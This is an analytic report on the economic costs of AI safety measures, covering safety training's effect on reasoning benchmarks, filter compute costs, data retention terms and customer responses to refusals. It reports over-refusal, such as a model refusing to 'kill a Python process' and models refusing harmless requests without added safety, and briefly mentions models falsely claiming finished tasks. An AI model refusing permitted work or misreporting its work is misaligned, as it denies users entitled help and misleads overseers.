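| Omitting a factor that raises safety but lowers sales, or the reverse | Blaming DALL·E 2's restrictions for all the users who preferred rival image generators, although the products differed in other ways | Safety looks too costly |
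| Reverse causation | Finding that richer developers have larger safety teams and concluding that the teams made them rich | Safety looks too profitable |
| Measuring too soon | Comparing the cost of outside testing with sales in the next three months, before cautious customers have had time to respond | Safety looks too costly |
| Ignoring why a company changed | Comparing sales before and after a developer tightened its filters because of a scandal | Safety looks too costly |
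| Ratings influenced by success | Comparing revenue with safety scores from experts who already know which developers are winning | Safety looks too profitable |
| Generalising from measures that companies were willing to take | Using the effect of an inexpensive filter to predict the effect of a year's pause | Safety looks too cheap |
| Treating the cost of misconduct as the profit from preventing it | Counting the whole fall in a developer's share price after an accident as a gain from safety, without subtracting the cost of prevention | Safety looks too profitable |
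| Choosing among many models | Trying several safety scores, time periods and measures of success, and reporting only the combination that gives a clear result | Either direction |

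## Whether safety work makes models less capable

Researchers can avoid many of those mistakes by testing one model before and after safety training instead of comparing a handful of companies. Any change in the model's scores must then come from the safety training or from chance.

Safety work can also hold a developer back without damaging any model, by using chips and researchers that could have gone to the developer's next model. Tests of the current model can't detect that loss.

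### Prompts and human feedback

In early experiments, small models lost more capability than large ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested a prompt of about 4,600 words, which contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt improved coding only in the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a simpler language test, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though the format of the questions affected scores much more.

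Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports what happened when Anthropic used people's ratings to train models to be helpful and harmless. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples, and did as well as before when shown a few examples first.

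OpenAI's InstructGPT lost more capability. The table shows how its largest version scored on tests that gave it a few examples before each question, as reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

| Test | GPT-3 | After training on human feedback | With original training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
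| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The researchers produced the last column by calculating two adjustments at every step of training and applying them together. One made people rate the model's answers more highly, and the other made the model better at predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. Using both doubled the training time, but a simpler method, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, didn't recover the losses even when they made the penalty 100 times stronger than usual.

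Mixing in old training data helped less when the model saw no examples before each question. In that setting, its DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in the old data raised it only to 15.2.

Most of this training taught models to follow instructions, so the results don't show how teaching a model to refuse harmful requests affects its capabilities.

### Safety training for reasoning models

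*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured that cost directly for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every refusal followed the same short piece of reasoning. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

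The table shows the share of correct answers on a mathematics contest (AIME), a test of PhD-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500). The last column shows how many of 1,000 new harmful questions the model answered harmfully.

| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
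| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain instead | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model far more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated these answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before that training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. The SafeChain paper had reported that the method could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found no such improvement.

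The researchers also tested two other open models on GPQA. Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, LIMO, by eight points, while LIMO's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

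### Why safety examples can disturb reasoning

One of them then helped find a way to avoid much of the damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text that another model or a person had written.

During this kind of training, the model assigns a probability to each word of an example, and the training method adjusts the model's parameters to make those words more likely. The error for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 50% has an error of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has an error of 4.6. Text in an unfamiliar style contains more unlikely words, so it causes larger adjustments. The model uses many of the same parameters for refusals and mathematics, so training it to imitate someone else's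 refusals can also change how it solves equations.

Before training the model, Xie and colleagues therefore asked it to rewrite each safety example in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long, or commented on the instructions instead of following them, they used the original. The table shows the results for the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1. R1-ACT and STAR-1 are safety datasets for training a model to judge a request before deciding how to respond. The safety score is the share of safe responses to harmful requests.

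| Model and safety data | Reasoning before | Reasoning after original examples | Reasoning after rewritten examples | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 7 billion, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 32 billion, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

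Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss in the first row but only a fifth of the loss with STAR-1, so unfamiliar wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Rewriting also made the larger model a little less safe. On one test of disguised harmful requests, the share of its responses that were safe fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Increasing the number of original examples lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the number of examples held at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% when the model had rewritten none of them to 66.4% when it had rewritten all of them. An earlier result from Huang and colleagues also fits the explanation. SafeChain, whose text came from a DeepSeek model, lowered a related DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, though it also made that model only slightly safer.

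The loss in reasoning disappeared in one version of the experiment. Xie and colleagues froze the original weights of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained a small set of added weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. The model's average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the 57.8% it had before safety training, and its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. This is a single result from a small model, but it shows that a developer can add safety training after reasoning training without a measurable loss in reasoning.

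### Protecting reasoning during training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning with a formula:

Tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

θ₀ and θ are the model's parameters before and after safety training, and J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. If the score improves after safety training, this tax is zero rather than negative, as a simple difference between the two scores would be.

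Counting improvements as zero tax can make the average tax across many models too high. Suppose safety training has no real effect, but chance raises half the models' scores by two points and lowers the other half's by two. The average tax would be one point even though the average change in score is zero.

SAVeR² trains the model mostly on its own answers, rewarding it for recognising harmful requests, refusing them and offering safe advice. The same training includes mathematics, programming and general knowledge problems. At each step the method calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

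Corrected adjustment = s − [min(0, s · r) ÷ |r|²] × r

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). The product s · r is −2, which is negative because s would lower the second parameter while r would raise it. The corrected adjustment is (3, 0), which keeps the whole change to the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged.

The correction is exact only for very small steps. Larger steps can still damage reasoning, but Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total damage, and this limit shrinks as the steps get smaller.

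| Model size | General ability before | General ability after | Tax | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 0 | 94.3 |

These averages include some losses on individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, while its scores on other tests rose. The researchers also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

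The correction explains only part of the success. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on the mathematics test, and about one point lower on the programming test. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a single reward for safe answers and none of these protections, lowered general ability by four points in the 7-billion model and one point in the 14-billion model. Those losses are far smaller than the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost under DirectRefusal. Much of the loss in the 2025 experiments therefore seems to come from their crude training method, in which a model learns to copy a thousand refusals and trains on nothing else.

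### From open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used small open models and added safety training at the end, whereas leading developers work on safety and capability together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure simplifies how DeepSeek made R1, whose last stage of training aimed to make the model helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". A commercial developer would also notice a 31-point loss before release and change its method. The large losses are therefore better evidence of what careless safety training can do than of what a leading developer's customers experience.

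A finished model can be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The comparison is weakened by other differences between the models' developers, including how hard they worked on safety. The paper also found that later training can erode a model's safety, and recommended making safety a core goal of that training instead of putting it second to general ability.

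The early finding that larger models lose less capability may not hold for reasoning models. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, training on STAR-1 lowered scores by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. Xie and colleagues found the opposite pattern with DirectRefusal. On the three tests they gave to both sizes, the 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 26.

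Some developers have published comparisons of their own. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after training on human feedback. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its average barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but individual results moved in both directions:

| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions test, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
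| Law school admissions test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| College admissions test, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| College admissions test, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

This is good evidence that the package of training didn't make GPT-4 much worse at exams. It is weaker evidence about safety training alone, because the package also taught the model to follow instructions. If instruction training added 2 points and safety training took away 1.7, the average would still have risen by 0.3. GPT-4 was also an earlier kind of model that did not reason at length before answering.

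Anthropic has the models needed for a cleaner test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards, so a difference between their scores would measure the effect of the safeguards. The card also mentions a "helpful-only" version from the training process. Comparing that version with Mythos would come much closer to measuring the effect of training the model to be harmless.

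Public rankings can mix a model's own capability with the effect of its safeguards. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5, safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The company counted the older model's answers in Fable's score. If the older model scored 20 points lower on those tasks, Fable's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points with no change in its own capability.

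Developers can also use safeguards such as filters instead of retraining a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to more than 20% of the questions in one test, and that a filter reduced this to about 10%. The filter doesn't affect R1's ability to reason, but it makes the product refuse more often.

### How precise the measurements are

In two of these studies, Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment. Both teams trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same number of passes through the data and the same learning rate. The model's score on MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in the first study and from 92.6% to 74.4% in the second. On AIME, which has only 30 questions, the model went from 12 correct answers to four in the first study and from eight to six in the second. Both teams found a loss, but the first team's was more than twice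 as large on both tests.

Losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The taxes of a point or less that the best methods produce could be, since a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 no longer distinguish well between the best models. If a developer reports that its safety training had no effect on a test where every good model scores about the same, that reveals little about the effect on harder tasks.

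### Computing power and staff

Safety training itself can take little computing power. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight advanced chips. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 1.8% as much computing power as GPT-3, according to figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. That percentage excludes earlier experiments and the work of about 40 contractors who wrote and rated answers.

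Research on how to make future models safe can take much more computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

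Even if OpenAI had delivered everything it promised, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for the team and then doubled its total number of chips every year, that share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

Suppose two developers have the same budget, and the computing power used for leading models quadruples every year. If one reserves 10% of its computing power for safety and the other reserves none, the first will reach any given amount of computing for its models about four weeks later. If it reserves 20%, the delay is about eight weeks. The delay stays the same each year unless it reduces the developer's revenue and therefore its next budget, as the race argument predicts.

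Outsiders can't easily check what share of a developer's spending goes to safety, because much safety research also improves the product. In its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. These are safety findings, but any customer who uses the model to write software would also pay for these improvements. Tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon are much closer to pure safety work.

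Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers. Sixty of them work on weapons tests and filters, and 140 on making the model honest and obedient. The developer could truthfully say that 6% or 20% of its researchers work on safety, depending on whether it counts the second group. A company interested purely in sales would drop only the first group's work. If half of that group joined because of the company's mission and would leave if their safety work ended, only 30 people would be free to make the models more capable.

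## What refusals and safeguards cost in use

A filter leaves a model's abilities unchanged, but it runs every time a customer uses the product, so its drawbacks grow with sales. It uses computing power, may make the user wait, and will block some harmless requests. Some safeguards also work only if customers accept conditions, such as letting the developer keep their data for review.

### Computing power and waiting time

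Anthropic has published the costs of two generations of filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*), one AI model checked each request and another checked the answer. Together they added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began with a single larger filter that read each answer alongside the request. It protected better than the 2025 pair of filters but cost about 50% more. To save money, they then screened every exchange with a cheaper filter and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a more accurate filter.

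Suppose the accurate filter costs $3 per thousand exchanges and the cheap one $1, which is about the real ratio. Running the accurate filter on 100,000 exchanges would cost $300. Screening them all with the cheap filter would cost $100, and rechecking 10,000 with the accurate one would add $30, for $130 in total. Newer models and faster software reduced the cost further.

Finally, they replaced the lightweight filter with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra compute. The table combines these relative amounts of compute with the 2025 figure. The two middle percentages are rough because the filters protected different models.

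| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 filters | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 filters | 1 | 23.7% |
| Single larger filter | 1.5 | about 36% |
| Cheap filter, then accurate filter | 0.28 | about 7% |
| Probe, then accurate filter with a probe | 0.04 | about 1% |

If a developer spends $5 billion a quarter on running its models, the 2025 filters would add about $1.2 billion and the 2026 version about $50 million, or 1%. A rival without filters could undercut the developer easily in the first case but hardly at all in the second. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller, cheaper model.

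How long users wait depends on when the filter checks the answer. If the model takes 20 seconds to write an answer and the filter checks only finished answers, the user sees nothing for at least 20 seconds. Cunningham and colleagues' filters check the text in batches as the model writes it, so the user can start reading much sooner.

### Harmless requests blocked or passed to a weaker model

The 2025 filters raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version would have refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, in which the filter recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it, so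 the test couldn't show how customers would react.

Safeguards that cover more subjects intervene more often. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 also covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic said they passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk*. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because some of those interventions were presumably justified and a session can contain many requests.

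A customer whose request goes to an older model loses less than one who gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores that can be used to estimate the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that five-point gap could be due to chance, because each model's score on a related test had a standard error of about four points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, so Fable still led that model with its safeguards in place.

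In Fable 5.1, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards also intervene about 60% less often per coding session, and its biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and basic biology. Part of the cybersecurity drop came from a rule change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure accuracy alone.

Over-refusal is very rare in some subjects. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six leading models 40,800 questions about 400 books, half of which people had tried to restrict in American schools or libraries. The models refused 30 times, or 0.07%. Instead they gave warnings, which were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. Customers may also find unnecessary warnings irritating, but a count of refusals doesn't include them.

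### Keeping customers' data

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it or their cloud provider keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. This overrode agreements that had let many of them use Claude with no data kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some misuse, such as a spying campaign, becomes visible only across many requests, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss it. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked them to in writing.

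Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many businesses found the data retention rule difficult, especially in regulated industries. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, accounts set to keep no data get an error when they call a model that requires retention. According to AI CERTs, citing The Verge and Reuters, Microsoft stopped offering Fable to its own employees while it reviewed the terms but kept selling it to customers. Customers could still use older Claude models on the old terms, so Anthropic didn't necessarily lose all their business.

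After 12 weeks, Anthropic agreed to replace its data retention requirement, under pressure from customers and after OpenAI had begun offering zero retention, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new arrangement, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated system scans the data for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The arrangement entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Customers without Anthropic's authorisation must still accept 30-day retention, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

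In the new design, Anthropic kept the monitoring and gave up the data, which supports its claim that it wanted the data for safety and not for training. This support is limited because Anthropic changed the design only after customers objected.

Anthropic probably loses fewer customers under the new design, but the design shifts some of the expense to customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and need staff to review alerts. The design may also protect the public less, because it relies on each customer to act on alerts about its own users.

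The original rule was in force for about two months of Anthropic's weak third quarter. Mowshowitz gives several other reasons for the weakness, so the quarter's results can't show how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule.

### How people rate refusals

In 2025 Stefan Pasch studied about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same request. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds, but notes that Pasch made no causal adjustment. The requests that models refuse may differ from other requests in ways that also affect the vote.

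Even if refusals caused the whole drop, losing a vote is not the same as losing a customer. A voter can see another model's answer next to the refusal and choose it without paying anything. A paying customer usually sees only one answer, can rephrase the request, and judges the product on many other answers. If a model refused one request in 1,000, its overall win rate would fall only from 36% to 35.97%.

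The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged eight exchanges each and were given a motive for each request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for ones that could offend a particular group. Participants preferred a full answer whatever the motive. A partial answer, with general information but nothing anyone could act on, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

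Nine leading models rarely gave partial answers by default, so developers may be able to reduce the competitive cost of refusals by using such answers more often, without revealing anything more dangerous. But the study defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative while being deliberately vague. Customers who noticed the vagueness might trust the product less, and an experiment with single exchanges wouldn't detect that.

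*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. Each of 599 people saw 18 exchanges with no refusals, a few or many. Some refusals came with an explanation. The refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also didn't think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer. This suggests that customers won't take refusals as a sign of care, though they might react differently to a refusal on safety grounds.

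### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev measured behaviour in real conversations, using the element of chance in how models write. A model that gets the same request twice may answer it once and refuse it once. In one case, two people sent the open model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent, gangster-style speech. The person who got a refusal left, while the one who got an answer continued. Across many such requests, the difference in how often people continue gives an estimate of what a refusal causes:

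Effect = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over the refused conversations

Y₁ is 1 if the user sends another message after the refusal and 0 if not. Y₀ is what the same user would have done after an answer, which nobody can observe, so Kireyev estimated it from similar requests that the model did answer.

Kireyev compared requests by their meaning and by a score for how risky they seemed. One statistical model predicted the chance of a refusal, and others predicted the chance that the user would continue. Kireyev then corrected the predictions using what users actually did. With enough data, this method gives the right answer if either kind of prediction is right, provided that no hidden factor affects both refusals and whether users continue.

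Users of the open model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The adjustment reduced the estimated effect of the refusal to 3 points, and the true effect could have been zero. People who send risky requests often stop early anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of the refusal.

The study covers 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Kireyev analysed four of the models with two groups of users each and the other 11 with one, which made 19 combinations. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user would continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the results.

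| Model and conversations | Effect on the chance of continuing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 points |
| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o, riskier conversations | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, general conversations | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 points (not significant) |
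| GPT-3.5-turbo, riskier conversations | +8.2 points (not significant) |

The same version of GPT-4o lost more than twice as much in general conversations as in riskier ones, so the loss depends partly on who is using the model. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which counted GPT-3.5-turbo's users as continuing even though many were probably frustrated. In 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text, they repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

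This study is the best available evidence on how refusals affect behaviour, but it doesn't measure lost customers. People in these collections were using free research services, and someone who ends one conversation may come back the next day. The study also covers only requests with some sign of risk, including harmful ones, where the developer wants the user to stop. Hidden factors could distort the estimates, though in six of the 13 combinations such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

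The total effect on conversations also depends on how often models refuse. If a model wrongly refuses 0.05% of opening requests and each refusal lowers the chance of continuing by 17.4 points, about one conversation in 11,500 ends early because of it. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the figure is about one in 1,500.

Even rare failures might matter if customers remember them. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. But customers who stayed may have had just as many failures, so the figure doesn't show that failures drove anyone away.

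### From false refusals to lost revenue

Suppose a developer earns $16.8 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that:

- all customers spend the same amount and make 1,000 harmless requests each in the quarter;
- false refusals fall evenly across customers and over time;
- each false refusal has the same small chance of making a customer leave for a rival;
- customers who leave don't return, and the filter attracts no new ones.

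On average these customers leave halfway through the quarter, so the developer loses half of what they would have spent:

Lost revenue ≈ ½ × revenue × requests per customer × false-refusal rate × chance of leaving after each refusal

| False-refusal rate | False refusals per customer | Loss if the chance of leaving is 0.1% | Loss if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | $4 million | $42 million |
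| 0.38% | 3.8 | $32 million | $320 million |

At a refusal rate of 0.05% and a 1% chance of leaving, the developer loses 0.5% of its customers. Those customers would have spent $84 million in the following quarter, so the loss grows even without new refusals. The result varies tenfold depending on the chance of leaving, which *RAW* doesn't measure.

In practice, biologists and security researchers get far more refusals than most people. If all the false refusals in the 0.05% case fell on 1% of customers, each of those customers would get 50 in a quarter. With a 1% chance of leaving after each refusal, about 40% of them would leave. The developer would lose slightly fewer customers in total than if the refusals were spread evenly, because each customer can leave only once, but it would lose much of one profession's business.

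Anthropic's access programmes could reduce this loss. They let approved security and life-science professionals use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, though at launch the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

### Refusals that add no safety

Some of this loss may be avoidable, because some refusals protect nobody. In one test, someone asked the open model Llama 2 how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. The model refused on the grounds that it could not assist in harming a living being.

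That example comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open models. They measured each model's over-refusal (the share of harmless requests it refused) and harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely). The correlation between the two was almost zero (−0.03). The table shows some results from OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would get far fewer refusals.

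| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused about 14 times as many harmless requests as Qwen-2.5-7B but was no safer on this test. So at least some of its refusals seem to have added no safety, and a developer with better methods could have avoided them.

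A correlation across models can't rule out a trade-off for individual developers. Suppose two developers have accurate methods and two have crude ones, and one developer in each pair chooses a strict setting.

| Developer | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, lenient | 2% | 6% |
| Accurate, strict | 6% | 2% |
| Crude, lenient | 6% | 10% |
| Crude, strict | 10% | 6% |

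The correlation across the four is exactly zero. Yet with either method, a developer that moves from lenient to strict refuses 4 points more harmless requests to answer 4 points fewer harmful ones. The correlation doesn't show this trade-off because it doesn't control for the quality of the methods.

A single model can also hide a pattern. Airavata did badly on both measures. Across the other 20 models, the published OR-Bench results have a correlation of about −0.4, which is the direction a trade-off would produce, though with so few models it could be chance.

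The safety scores are also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models judge every answer. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. Random errors of this kind push any correlation with those scores towards zero. The audit also left out commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o, whose developers may use better methods.

With a given filter, a developer can rarely block more harmful exchanges without also blocking more harmless ones. A filter typically gives each exchange a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold still blocks everything it blocked before, and usually more exchanges of both kinds. A developer can avoid this trade-off only by improving the filter, as Anthropic did between 2025 and 2026, when its false refusals fell and testers found serious weaknesses less often.

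## Whether customers favour or avoid safer developers

A customer annoyed by a safety filter can put up with it, use another of the developer's models or go to a rival. Only the last choice puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Economists have begun to study such choices, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Changing models there takes little effort, so a loss of customers should show up quickly.

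### How customers choose a model

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and studied the release of three new ones. Customers took up each new model quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more use than any of the cheap, fast models that Fradkin compared it with. None of those models lost use at the time, so Gemini seems to have attracted new demand.

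Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the pieces of words by which developers charge) and Gemini cost $1.25. Claude also scored lower on a coding test, at 60.4% without extended reasoning, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. However, Google was limiting how much customers could use an early free version of Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that tests don't measure, that coding tools may have worked better with it, or that customers may have liked the brand.

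*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the rest of the year and added data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The most popular model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

Individual companies were more loyal than this turnover suggests. In any month, more than half of them used only one model. Most of the others gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which the researchers took as a sign that these companies were trying out alternatives. Fradkin had found that popular apps used a mix of models, but an app can have thousands of users who each choose their own model.

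Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens for *State of AI*, OpenRouter's own study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that a capable new open model, one that anyone can download and run, could win substantial use within weeks, and concluded that customers could switch easily. OpenRouter has an interest in this conclusion because it earns a fee of about 5% on what customers spend and depends on their wanting access to many models.

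Customers can run open models without the filters that the developer would use. According to Demirer and colleagues, open models also cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Yet their share of use stayed below 30% in that study, while Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third by late 2025. Most use therefore went to closed models, whose developers can enforce safeguards, which suggests that safeguards do not drive most customers away. But closed models may also be more reliable or work better with customers' software, so customers may choose them despite disliking the safeguards.

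None of the three studies isolates the effect of safety. Fradkin's list of differences between models includes speed, downtime, licence terms and "vibes", but not refusals or safeguards. Price and test scores don't fully explain Claude's popularity, and trust in Anthropic's safety work may or may not account for part of the rest. Demirer and colleagues collected data on how long each hosting company on OpenRouter keeps customers' data, but they studied prices and performance and didn't test whether customers avoid hosts that keep data longer.

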